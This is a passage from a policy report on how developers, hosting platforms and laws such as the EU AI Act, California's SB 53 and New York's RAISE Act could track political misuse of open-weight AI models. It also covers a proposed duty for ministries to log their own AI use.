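A developer could also give the weights only to people it has checked. Özcan and colleagues suggest verified-access programmes for models that are too risky for general release but useful to science. They compare these programmes with dbGaP, an American database of genetic and health information, and UK Biobank, both of which restrict sensitive data to approved researchers.

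Under such a programme, the developer would know who had received the file and could refuse a known propaganda contractor, but it still wouldn't see what recipients asked the model. Vetting also works poorly against a government, because a security ministry can apply through a real university or medical institute.

A single leak can defeat a policy of sharing a model only with approved recipients. Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and copies were soon circulating publicly. Kapoor and colleagues cite this as evidence that such restrictions are hard to enforce. A developer could trace a leak by putting a different hidden mark in each copy, if the mark survived later changes to the model. The mark would identify the first recipient, but not the people who used the leaked copy.

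Özcan and colleagues also propose sandboxes, where researchers work with a model on controlled machines without receiving the weights. Sandboxes preserve usage records because the weights never become public, so they are an alternative to open release and can't restore visibility once weights have been released.

### Shared incident reporting

Once weights are public, the companies that host and distribute them may know more than the developer about who uses them and for what. Tse and colleagues regard their platforms as the main place where anyone can still check customers and monitor use, and recommend shared early-warning systems. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could also agree with hosts to watch for particular kinds of misuse.

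In the LAMEHUG attack, for example, a host that had found the program's instructions in its logs could have sent the wording to other hosts to search for. A shared system might also connect a propaganda network on one platform with API accounts at another company.

Such a system would contain only what its members could see. A host's report might reveal a customer who later moved to a private server, but the record would end with the move. Many incidents on private machines would enter the system only after a victim, journalist or police force discovered them.

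The shared records would need limits. A list of suspected plotters shared automatically among 20 companies is easier to steal than one held by a single company, and a false accusation could cut someone off from all of them. Sharing technical details such as prompts and server addresses, without customers' names, would avoid part of this problem and still help hosts recognise the same operation.

### What the law requires of open-weight developers

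#### The European Union

The EU AI Act exempts many openly licensed models from some documentation duties, but not those it treats as posing systemic risk. According to Tse and colleagues, developers of those models must test them, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks, among other duties. The code of practice explains how companies can comply.

The Act counts breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights as serious incidents, so illegal surveillance of an opposition party could qualify. But the duty to report doesn't give the developer a new way to find out about such surveillance. If a newspaper revealed that a ministry was using an open-weight model for this, the developer could report the newspaper's findings but add little from its own records.

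Someone who changes a model substantially can become its legal provider, with duties of their own. The European Commission's guidelines suggest a rough test of whether the change took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Fine-tuning a model to recognise dissidents' slang would take a tiny fraction of that.

The Act's rules for high-risk systems may eventually reveal more, because they also apply to the organisation that uses the AI. When those rules take effect, public authorities will have to register many such systems in an EU database, wherever the model runs. Police entries will go into a part that the public can't read, and systems used exclusively for national security are exempt. A ministry that knowingly breaks the law might not register its systems.

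#### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish a report before they release a frontier model. According to Brookings, the report covers the model's capabilities, intended uses and restrictions, along with assessments of catastrophic risk. Anyone can read it after the weights are public, but it can't show who is using the model.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Since the deadline starts at discovery, a developer that never learns of an incident never has to report it. Most political misuse would not have to be reported even if the developer discovered it, because acts like compiling a list of dissidents aren't among the routes to catastrophe given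 in *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*.

The state may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). If a suspect were among the recipients, the report would warn them.

SB 53 may be more useful against plots inside an AI company. Large developers must summarize for the state any assessments of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of frontier models, according to Sidley Austin's copy of the bill text. They must do this even if they release their models openly. But these summaries are much less detailed than a log of what executives asked the model to do.

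Many open-weight models may fall outside California's SB 53, which covers models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per active weight for each token of text. GLM-5.3 uses 40 billion weights per token, so it would reach California's threshold only after about 420 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion in 2025. Later rounds of training also count, but they would have to be enormous to make up the difference. The EU presumes systemic risk at a tenth of California's threshold, which GLM-5.3 would reach at about 42 trillion tokens, so it could fall on either side.

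New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's approach but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for developers to report an incident. This will help when a developer knows that something has gone wrong, but the developer usually won't know if the model is running on a private machine.

#### A duty on official users

A legislature that wanted to see how its government used AI could require ministries to log their use of any model, including downloaded ones, and deposit an encrypted copy of the logs each night with an independent body, while a court held the key. That would give a later inquiry evidence that officials couldn't erase by wiping their computers, as police suspect happened in South Korea. Since only government bodies would have to comply, private users would keep their privacy.

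Officials could still evade the rule by using an unregistered laptop. A faction with a few trusted members might do so easily, but a ministry that processed millions of letters would need many staff to ignore the rule every day. The law would also have to be in force, with courts willing to apply it, before anyone tried to seize power.
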